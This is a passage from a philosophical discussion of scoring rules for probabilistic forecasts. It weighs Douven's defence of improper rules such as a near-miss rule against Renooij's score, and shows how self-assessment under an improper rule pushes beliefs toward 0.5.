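Douven argues that the right scoring rule depends on its purpose, and that an improper rule can be acceptable for some purposes. This is the best general defence of Renooij's score, so the case for the score depends on what the verifier wants to do with the result.

Someone judging a single forecast, such as a doctor deciding how far to rely on a prediction about one patient, needs to know how wrong it is likely to be. Averaging the forecast's score over the possible truths is the right way to calculate this, provided that the doctor uses everything he knows. In the example of the new forecaster who might be tossing a coin, a forecast of certainty has an expected Brier score of 0.04 after the positive test, rather than the 0.10 calculated from the test alone. Circularity does no harm here, because the doctor is trying to find out about the patient rather than to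 reward forecasters.

Ranking forecasters is different because it requires comparing them over many cases. Douven suggests that an investment company could use an improper rule to pick people who are good at predicting the stock market, as long as it didn't tell them the rule. A television network choosing a weather forecaster from past records wouldn't need to keep the rule secret, since the forecasts already exist. An improper rule may measure something the employer values, and Douven gives the example of a rule that gives more credit for near misses. If a student gets a C, a teacher who expected a B was closer than one who expected an A, but the ordinary Brier score ignores this.

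His argument removes one objection to Renooij's score but leaves the more serious one, that it underrates forecasters who know more than the verifier. The company probably most wants to hire those forecasters, and keeping the rule secret doesn't change their ranking. An employer who values agreement with the published evidence more than accuracy might reasonably choose such a score, but he should know that it measures that agreement.

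An improper rule is hard to defend when the score is meant to encourage honest forecasts. Renooij's reply that forecasters may not know the rule doesn't apply if the rule is published. Douven notes that an organisation can use two rules, a proper one to set forecasters' pay and an undisclosed improper one to select them. That would preserve the incentive to forecast honestly, but the selection would still favour the wrong people if the improper rule penalised justified precision.

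Douven also considers what happens when people use an improper rule to assess themselves. Under his near-miss rule, a person who wants the best expected score should change their probabilities, even though they have learned nothing. They can then improve their expected score by changing the probabilities again. In Douven's example, three imaginary colleagues start with different beliefs about a student's grade and all end up with the same probabilities, which depend only on the rule.

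Renooij's unscaled score has the same effect. With the 90% instrument, someone who is certain that the event will happen gets the best expected score by saying 0.82. If he adopts 0.82 as his belief and keeps repeating the process, his best forecast falls to 0.70, then 0.63, then 0.58. It approaches 0.5, which is what the verifier believed before anyone took a reading.
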